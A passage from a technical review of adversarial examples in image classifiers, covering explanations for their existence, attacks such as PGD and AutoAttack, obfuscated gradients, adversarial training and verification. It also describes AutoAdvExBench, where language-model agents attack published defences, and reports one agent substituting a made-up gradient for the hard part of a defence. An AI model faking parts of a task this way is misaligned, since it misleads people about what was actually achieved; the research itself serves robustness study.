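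Suppose two independent measurements distinguish cats from dogs. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If both are normally distributed, the first alone classifies 84 per cent of animals correctly, the second alone 97.7 per cent, and the best combination 98.7 per cent. That combination is x₁ + 200x₂, which gives a typical cat a score of 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering both measurements by 0.03 reduces the score by 6.03, to −1.03, so the classifier labels the cat a dog. More training data would not help, because the most accurate classifier is fragile. Ignoring the second measurement would make the classifier more robust but reduce its accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points.

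Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case of two Gaussian clusters and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two notions of distance, the one that best separates the clusters and the one that limits the attacker. They also note that for some distributions, standard training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

To find out whether real images contain such features, they ran an experiment in which the labels look wrong:

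1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every bird as a cat.
3. Perturb the image slightly (by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance) so that the network assigns it the new label.
4. Train a fresh network on the perturbed images with their new labels.
5. Test that network on the original, correctly labelled test images.

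A bird labelled as a cat still looks like a bird to people, so a network that learned what people see should do badly in step 5. With random labels, the fresh network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. With the fixed rule, it reached 43.7 per cent. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 per cent. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify unaltered images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

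Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They rebuilt each training image by starting from an unrelated image and changing it until the last hidden layer of an already robust network responded to it as it did to the original. Standard training on these rebuilt images produced a partly robust network. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network classified 42.2 per cent of test images correctly under attack at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent for an ordinary network. At ε = 8/255 it classified only 2.0 per cent correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly on adversarial examples.

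The reason for this gap is disputed. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took it as a sign that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues instead blame the way the images were rebuilt. When they rebuilt the images again using the network trained on the first set, the results resembled the images made from an ordinary network. The partly robust network had evidently gone back to fragile features, so a set of images doesn't determine which features a network will extract from it.

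### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment drew several replies in the online journal Distill. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested a less surprising explanation for the accuracy, that the network was learning from small traces of ordinary, robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Under random relabelling, the feature averages 0 among the images labelled "cat". If the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the new label, the average becomes 0.1, and a fresh network can learn from that difference. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 per cent accuracy, out of 88 per cent, on a random-label set.

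The fixed rule avoids this problem. In a dog relabelled as a cat, the robust feature moves only from −1 to −0.9, so it still indicates the wrong answer. The 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 per cent.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran attacked one network while penalising any change that also misled ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. He then tested whether the resulting examples fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them. The third column of the table gives the fresh network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and the fourth gives its accuracy when the test labels are shifted in the same way as the training labels.

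| Attack | Fools a new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both kinds of attack fooled the original network more than 98 per cent of the time. But a network trained on the non-transferring examples learned only to label birds as cats, as a person taught from the same examples would.

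Engstrom and colleagues accept this result. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing other faults in a network will not remove every adversarial example. They also say that networks trained under the fixed rule follow the fragile features more than the robust ones. Nakkiran's standard ℓ∞ attack gave the opposite order, 23.7 against 40.4 per cent, so the preference depends on the attack and its size.

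Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile features. Its images are all white (+1) or all black (−1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ change up to 0.9. He trained a standard network on 10,000 such images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. It became this fragile because fitting the wrong labels required its output to change sharply between nearly identical images.

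Crawford and colleagues then measured how common such "bugs" are under an ordinary attack. For each adversarial example against a CIFAR-10 network, they compared how four separately trained copies responded to the original and altered images. They divided the difference in response by the usual difference between images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies responded almost identically to both images, so the weakness is specific to the attacked network. A score near 1 means the copies responded to the altered image as they would to an image of the other class. At ε = 1/255, 64.3 per cent of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6 per cent at 3/255, 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255.

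Bugs therefore seem to need smaller changes to the input than features do. Changing the copies' predictions took an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.013, or about 3 levels out of 255. This matters for verification because, at small distances, the adversarial example that sets the robust radius is often specific to one set of weights.

The two kinds also respond differently to image transformations and to a change of training method. Under the random flips, crops and colour shifts used in training, 95.1 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, while 85.7 per cent of those Crawford and colleagues built with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent but left the distance needed to change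 features at 0.013.

### High-dimensional geometry

A third family of explanations relies on high-dimensional geometry rather than what a network has learned. Most points of a high-dimensional sphere or cube lie close to any region that takes up a substantial share of it, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors take up even a small region, most correctly classified points may be close to an error.

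Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial case in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). Their two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Suppose a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. Even then, the average distance to the nearest error is only about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

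where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and n the number of dimensions. For an error rate of 0.1 per cent this gives 0.14, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the distance to 0.21.

The argument depends on the data covering the sphere evenly and on the network making some errors. It doesn't show that errors are unavoidable. A classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors, and no change smaller than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point.

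Ali Shafahi and colleagues asked in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) what holds for any classifier on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ of possible images. They consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, which is true of every class except possibly one. They also assume that the density of the class's images never exceeds some number V, where V = 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. The share of these images that are correctly classified and have no adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is then at most

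V · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

With V = 1 and ε = 1, this is 0.7 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the images are misclassified or vulnerable. For comparison, two random points in the 784-dimensional MNIST cube are about 11 apart.

Natural images satisfy the density assumption only with an enormous V. Suppose 400 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST class always stay in the darkest tenth of their range. The class then occupies at most 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the cube, so V is at least 10⁴⁰⁰. The limit falls below 100 per cent only when ε reaches about 17, in a cube whose longest diagonal is 28. The theorem still holds for images like these, but it guarantees nothing at the distances people care about.

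*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also suggests that geometry alone may not explain the vulnerability. It extends the geometric arguments to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, and finds in experiments that key assumptions fail. The results on CIFAR-10 support this view. The network trained on adversarial examples and the ordinary one take inputs of the same dimension, yet at 8/255 the first classifies 61.6 per cent of images correctly under attack and the second 0.7 per cent.

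Geometric arguments may explain more about untrained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies them to convolutional networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work. Fragile features of the data can't cause adversarial examples in a network that hasn't been trained on any data. But training moves the weights far from random, so a result about random networks need not apply to trained ones.

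### Too few training examples

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a training set can be large enough for accuracy and still too small for robustness. In their setting, which uses two Gaussian clusters, a single example is enough for high accuracy, but the number needed for ℓ∞ robustness grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

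A calculation with 3,072 inputs shows why. Each input averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with independent noise of standard deviation 5. The ideal linear classifier weights every input equally. A simple way to learn the weights is to average the training examples after flipping the signs of those from the second class.

With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 5. The noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of terms, so accuracy is about 98 per cent. But an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise doesn't cancel in that sum because every term is positive. The sum is about 12,500, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the average score of 3,072 by 3,125, and accuracy falls to about half. With ten examples the sum is only about 4,600, so the same attack lowers the score by 1,160, and accuracy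 under attack stays above 99.9 per cent.

This is the linear calculation again, but now the harmful weights are explained as noise left over from a small sample. One objection is that the clusters are artificial. Every input in them is equally informative, so the ideal classifier is robust and more data leads to it. In the example of cats and dogs, the ideal classifier is fragile, so more data would not make the network robust.

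### Features in superposition

The most recent explanation comes from interpretability research, which studies what the values inside a network represent. A network often seems to represent a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store more than 20 by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also changes the reading of others.

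A small linear network shows how an attacker can use this. It has four inputs, which measure the evidence for four classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. It has only two hidden units, so it stores the classes as the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The four logits are then

x₁ − x₃,  x₂ − x₄,  x₃ − x₁,  x₄ − x₂

For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the network correctly chooses class 1, by 0.6 to 0.5. Changing three of the inputs by 0.04 gives (0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its logit is now 0.52, while that of class 2 is 0.54. The evidence for class 3, which is irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2, lowered the logit of class 1 enough to change the result. With four hidden units, the network could have kept the classes separate and produced logits of 0.56 and 0.54.

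Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on this kind of task. They derived the best perturbation from the overlaps between directions and compared it with the one a standard gradient attack found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 hidden units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. When there were as many hidden units as classes, they found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts.

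They also found that transfer depends on how networks arrange their features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often features are absent, which controls the amount of superposition. Because these networks don't classify their input, they measured vulnerability by how much an attack could increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Training on adversarial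 examples reduced superposition.

The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct because, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on versions of an ImageNet network with different levels of robustness. A sparse autoencoder tries to describe a layer's values as a sum of a few features. The more robust versions were easier to describe this way, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, a standard attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the theory, but training on adversarial examples may change a network in other ways that make it easier to describe.

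Stevinson and colleagues came closer to a direct test by inserting a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they measured how well the overlaps between class directions predict an attack's effect on the logits of the eight classes not involved in it. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.89 with 2 units in the narrow layer. With 10 units it was 0.16, and attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on the wider network, although its earlier layers may also have superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

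### Which explanations can hold together

The linear calculation and boundary tilting are compatible with nearly all the other explanations, because they describe how a network's weights make it fragile but not why it has those weights. Fragile features, fitted noise, small samples and superposition are four possible reasons, and all four could apply to the same network. However, they imply different ways to make the network more robust.

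Training on more data would distinguish two of these explanations. If the harmful weights are noise from a small sample, robust radii should grow with the training set. If they reflect fragile features that predict the label, the radii should level off while accuracy stays high. The experiment would have to keep the network architecture and the type of image fixed.

Varying a network's width would help distinguish the fragile-features explanation from the superposition one. A wider network trained on the same data should have equally fragile features if the fragility lies in the data, whereas it should be more robust if the fragility comes from how the network stores features, because it has more room to store them. The relabelling experiment cannot settle this, because Gorton and Lewis can also explain its result. A perturbation that works through interference is still a mixture of features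 useful to the network.

Transfer is easier to test, since it only requires running an adversarial example through other networks. Nakkiran's examples and those of Crawford and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer if they exploit features but not if they exploit bugs. The 5 per cent transfer rate in the superposition experiments complicates this reading, because two networks can represent the same features in different arrangements, and an attack that exploits one arrangement will then fail on the other. Some of the adversarial examples that Crawford and colleagues count as bugs may therefore come from superposition.

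## How does an attack search for a violation?

An attack looks for an adversarial example by trying to solve

minimise margin(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

An attack doesn't need to find the smallest margin in the set, because any input with a margin of zero or less is already an adversarial example. If the attack stops at an input with a margin of 0.2, we know only that the smallest margin is at most 0.2. A verifier computes lower bounds on the smallest margin.

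Papers usually maximise a loss instead of minimising the margin. A loss is a number that grows as the network gets closer to a mistake, such as the negative of the margin. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which most classifiers also use in training. It converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The loss is then −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

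### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument, takes a single step:

x′ = x₀ + ε · sign(∇L(x₀))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry. Every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. This is the best possible attack on a linear loss, but in a real network the gradient changes along the way and the step can overshoot. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) found that on some data sets this one-step attack left a few images correctly classified even when ε was very large.

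Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Biggio and colleagues had attacked PDF classifiers in much the same way. The version that became standard for images comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For the ℓ∞ norm, it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point x′ in the perturbation set.
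2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at x′ and add α · sign(gradient), where the step size α is smaller than ε.
3. Project x′ back into the perturbation set, by moving each pixel to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
4. Run the network on x′. If the margin is zero or less, return x′ as an adversarial example.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.
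6. If there is still no adversarial example, restart from step 1 with a new random point. After the last restart, report failure.

If a pixel starts at 0.05 and ε is 0.1, step 3 keeps it between 0 and 0.15. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used 20 steps of 0.15ε in an attack of this kind. Those steps can move a pixel a total of 3ε, enough to cross its whole permitted range of 2ε and move back.

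The restarts matter because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much these maxima differ by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box would be, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They conceded that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. The box has 784 or 3,072 dimensions, so 100,000 starting points cover very little of it.

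### The loss and the step size

Even with many restarts, PGD can fail because of the loss it climbs. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇f_y + the sum over i ≠ y of p_i·∇f_i

If we ignore the other classes, the digit with logits of 4.1 for "3", 2.6 for "7" and 0.5 for "8" has probabilities of about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so the gradient combines the slopes of the three logits with weights of −0.20, 0.18 and 0.02. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 leaves every prediction and every adversarial example unchanged. But the margin becomes 150, and the probability of "7" falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which rounds to zero in single precision. All three weights become zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD stays at its starting point. A tiny nonzero gradient would not have stopped PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs.

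The negative margin doesn't have this problem. Its gradient is the slope of the runner-up's logit minus the slope of the correct one, and scaling the logits leaves the signs unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that extreme scaling could in principle interfere with it. They propose dividing the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The digit's DLR is −1.5/3.6 ≈ −0.42 both before and after the multiplication.

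Cross-entropy loss can also be higher for a correctly classified input than for an adversarial example. Suppose the network assigns one input a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others, and assigns a second input 0.45 for the correct class and 0.50 for another class. The first input has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second is an adversarial example.

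On 43 networks, Croce and Hein's most effective fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84 per cent with cross-entropy, 50.42 per cent with the negative margin and 50.47 per cent with DLR. For most networks the choice of loss changes the measured accuracy by a few percentage points, but for a few it determines whether the network appears robust. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48 per cent accuracy under an attack with cross-entropy but 0 per cent under one with DLR.

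An early defence called defensive distillation worked largely by accident. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant and drops the division afterwards, which leaves the logits very large. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that existing attacks failed because of these large values. After shrinking the values and making two other small changes to a standard attack, they could alter 96.4 per cent of MNIST images so that the network assigned them to a wrong class of their choice.

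A fixed step size is another weakness. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best input so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

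### Searching at a fixed distance or for the nearest example

PGD tries to determine whether an adversarial example exists within ε of the input. Other attacks, such as the one Szegedy and colleagues used, choose a wrong label and look for the smallest change to the input that produces it. The size of that change is an estimate of the robust radius. It may be too high but can't be too low, because any adversarial example the attack finds is real.

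DeepFool searches for a violation by treating the network as linear. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point on the boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of |f(x₀)|/‖w‖₂ from the input x₀, along w. For a network, DeepFool replaces every logit with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the rival class whose approximate boundary is nearest, and moves to that boundary. It repeats this until the prediction changes, then enlarges the total change by 2 per cent to push the input across the true boundary.

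On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3 per cent of the image's ℓ2 length. The method of Szegedy and colleagues gave 2.4 per cent but took more than 50 seconds per image, against 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method needed 12 per cent, though the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because its inventors designed it for speed and for the ℓ∞ norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the nearest adversarial example.

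The DeepFool formula also ignores the valid range of pixels. On the two-pixel toy classifier, its ℓ∞ version moves directly to the invalid tie at (0.5, −0.05), which is 0.1 away, although the robust radius is 0.275. DeepFool's estimate is therefore an upper bound on the radius only if its final image is valid.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) kept Szegedy and colleagues' trade-off between distance and loss, but compared many losses and chose one built from the logits. They made versions of the attack for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts changed pixels. Defensive distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. The new attacks succeeded on every image despite this defense, and on undefended networks they found closer examples than earlier methods. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving upper bounds on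 robustness and proofs as giving lower bounds, and warn that a weak attack gives an upper bound too loose to be useful.

A fixed-ε attack can also estimate the radius. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* does this by repeating an attack inside a binary search over ε. A verifier allows a similar search, but a failed attack, unlike an unsat answer, doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within ε. The lower end of the interval is therefore only the largest distance at which the attack failed.

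### Combining attacks

Researchers who test their own defence have to choose a loss, a step size and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the defence look better. Croce and Hein wanted a test that leaves nothing to choose. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at one wrong class at a time, for nine classes
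- FAB, which looks for the nearest adversarial example, again for nine classes
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack targets each of the nine wrong classes, so it covers the same nine cases as a verifier's query. Targeting them separately can make the attack much more effective. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy to 37.54 per cent, compared with 49.40 per cent for five restarts of the version that accepts any wrong class.

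The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four of the tested networks under each attack. Pang et al., Xiao et al. and Zhang et al. published their networks in 2020. ε is about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
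| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Zhang, MNIST | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |

FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao's network, and the cross-entropy attack found almost none for Pang's, but in each case another attack found far more. Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the exception, the accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in an evaluation with 180 restarts, which took far more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a definitive one.

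Attacks without gradients need only the network's outputs. Square Attack is a random search that changes a square patch of the image, checks the new logits, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake. A transfer attack trains a substitute network and uses the substitute's gradients to find adversarial examples that may also fool the original. Transfer is usually the weaker method. Mądry and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network kept 64 per cent accuracy against transferred examples and 46 per cent against direct PGD. On MNIST, Square Attack was the most effective part of AutoAttack, or tied for most effective, on all nine networks tested.

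For Zhang's network, unusually, a verifier had also proved that at least 93.32 per cent of the test images are robust at this distance. AutoAttack shows that at most 93.96 per cent are, so only 64 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, true robust accuracy lies between verified accuracy and attacked accuracy. Most networks in the comparison had no useful lower limit, so a later attack could still reduce their scores substantially.

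### Why a failed attack proves nothing

PGD uses only the gradient at the current point, so it can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the network is still right, although an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the set. It can also get stuck where the loss is flat. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to a coarse set of values before classifying the image. Almost any tiny change to a pixel then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move the input, even though a larger change still alters the output.

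In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, to see how many owed their results to hidden gradients. Each defence was presented as able to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, using the same data sets and distances as the original papers.

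They used a different method for each way of hiding the gradient:

- If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attack runs it as normal but ignores it when calculating the gradient, as though the step left the image unchanged. The result is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations.
- If the defence changes the image at random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
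- If the defence runs a long optimisation loop on the image first, the attack rewrites the image in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Accuracy fell to 0 per cent for four of the seven defences and to 5 and 9 per cent for two others. The seventh, which the attacks broke only partly, kept 55 per cent accuracy. The two defences without hidden gradients both trained on adversarial examples. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy, and the other kept 15 per cent when the attack was limited to about half the distance.

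Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients may be hidden: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, a much larger ε hardly helps the attack, and the attack fails on some images even with no limit on ε. Pang's network clearly shows the second sign. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 35.82 per cent, while a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left it at 89.48 per cent.

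Other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as safe. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, focusing on defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had also said that the list might be incomplete. The signs can also appear on a robust network. For example, Square Attack beat every gradient attack on Zhang's MNIST network, although nearly all the images that survived have been proven robust. Failing the checklist is therefore a reason to try stronger attacks rather than proof of a weakness, and passing it is no evidence of robustness.

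### Training against an attack

The defence that has held up best uses the attack as part of training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

minimise over the weights θ: the average over training images of [ max over x′ in the perturbation set of L(θ, x′, y) ]

For each batch of images, the trainer first runs PGD against the current network to search for the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem. The trainer then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten PGD steps per batch, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as in standard training.

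Adversarial training works much better than defences that hide gradients. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network from the reported 89.62 per cent to 88.50, and that of the CIFAR-10 network by only three points. Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks in their comparison all used a variation of adversarial training.

If the inner maximum were exact, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network on the training images. But PGD returns only the worst input it found, so training lowers the loss at one point per image at a time and never checks the other allowed inputs. Training never perturbs test images at all, so the only way to learn whether a particular test image is robust is to attack it or run a verifier.

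The quality of the inner attack also matters, because training can lower the loss by making the attack fail instead of making the network robust. For example, it can change the gradients so that they point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues mention earlier defences in which training had this effect. A single-step attack is easier to defeat in this way than PGD, which recalculates the gradient after each step.

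### Current leaderboards and automated attackers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes it, covers more than 120 models and invites attacks tailored to individual defences, because researchers could otherwise tune a defence to resist only AutoAttack. The leaderboard also accepts networks that come with proofs, but its headline score is accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy. In early 2024 the leading CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, classified 93.27 per cent of clean images correctly and 71.07 per cent under AutoAttack. The best network in Croce and Hein's comparison four years earlier scored 59.53 per cent under attack.

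Tailored attacks take expert time, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do the work instead. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The language model receives a defence's code, a limit on the perturbation and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of those images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

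Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 13 or 17 per cent of the published defences (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the 51 published defences. In a later version of the benchmark, which also tested Claude Opus 4, the strongest combination of agents scored 87 per cent on the exercises and 37 per cent on the published defences. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's page of agent logs, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do in 2026.

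Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the published defence is broken, because some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings. A failure is even weaker evidence, and many failures had little to do with the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form. It obtained no gradient for another nine, and a useless one for nine more. In one case the agent had replaced the difficult part with a made-up gradient, the gradient of the sum of the pixels. Only two defences withstood PGD after a single gradient step had worked. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

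## How does a verifier find a violation or prove that there is none?

A ReLU is either active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, each logit is a linear function of the pixels. The verifier can then find the smallest margin by solving one linear program per wrong class, where a linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The time to solve a linear program grows only as a fixed power of its size. Verification is difficult because a ReLU can be active for some inputs in the perturbation set and inactive for others.

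Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, sort ReLUs by the range of their inputs. If a ReLU's input stays between l and u over the whole perturbation set, the ReLU is stably active when l ≥ 0, stably inactive when u ≤ 0, and unstable otherwise. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, each with its own linear programs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so if all of them were unstable, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

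Many of these combinations of ReLU states may be impossible. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches state along a straight line, and the 20 lines divide the square of allowed inputs into 91 regions, so only 91 of about a million combinations occur there. With two inputs the number has to be small, because 20 lines can divide a plane into at most 211 regions. But with 784 pixels as inputs, a layer of 784 ReLUs can in principle produce every combination.

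### Why verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is hard by translating another hard problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found one. The translation by Katz and colleagues works like this:

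1. Give the network one input per variable, equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. If x is a variable, its negation is 1 − x.
2. For each clause, whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. Add up the results and ask the verifier whether the sum can equal the number of clauses.

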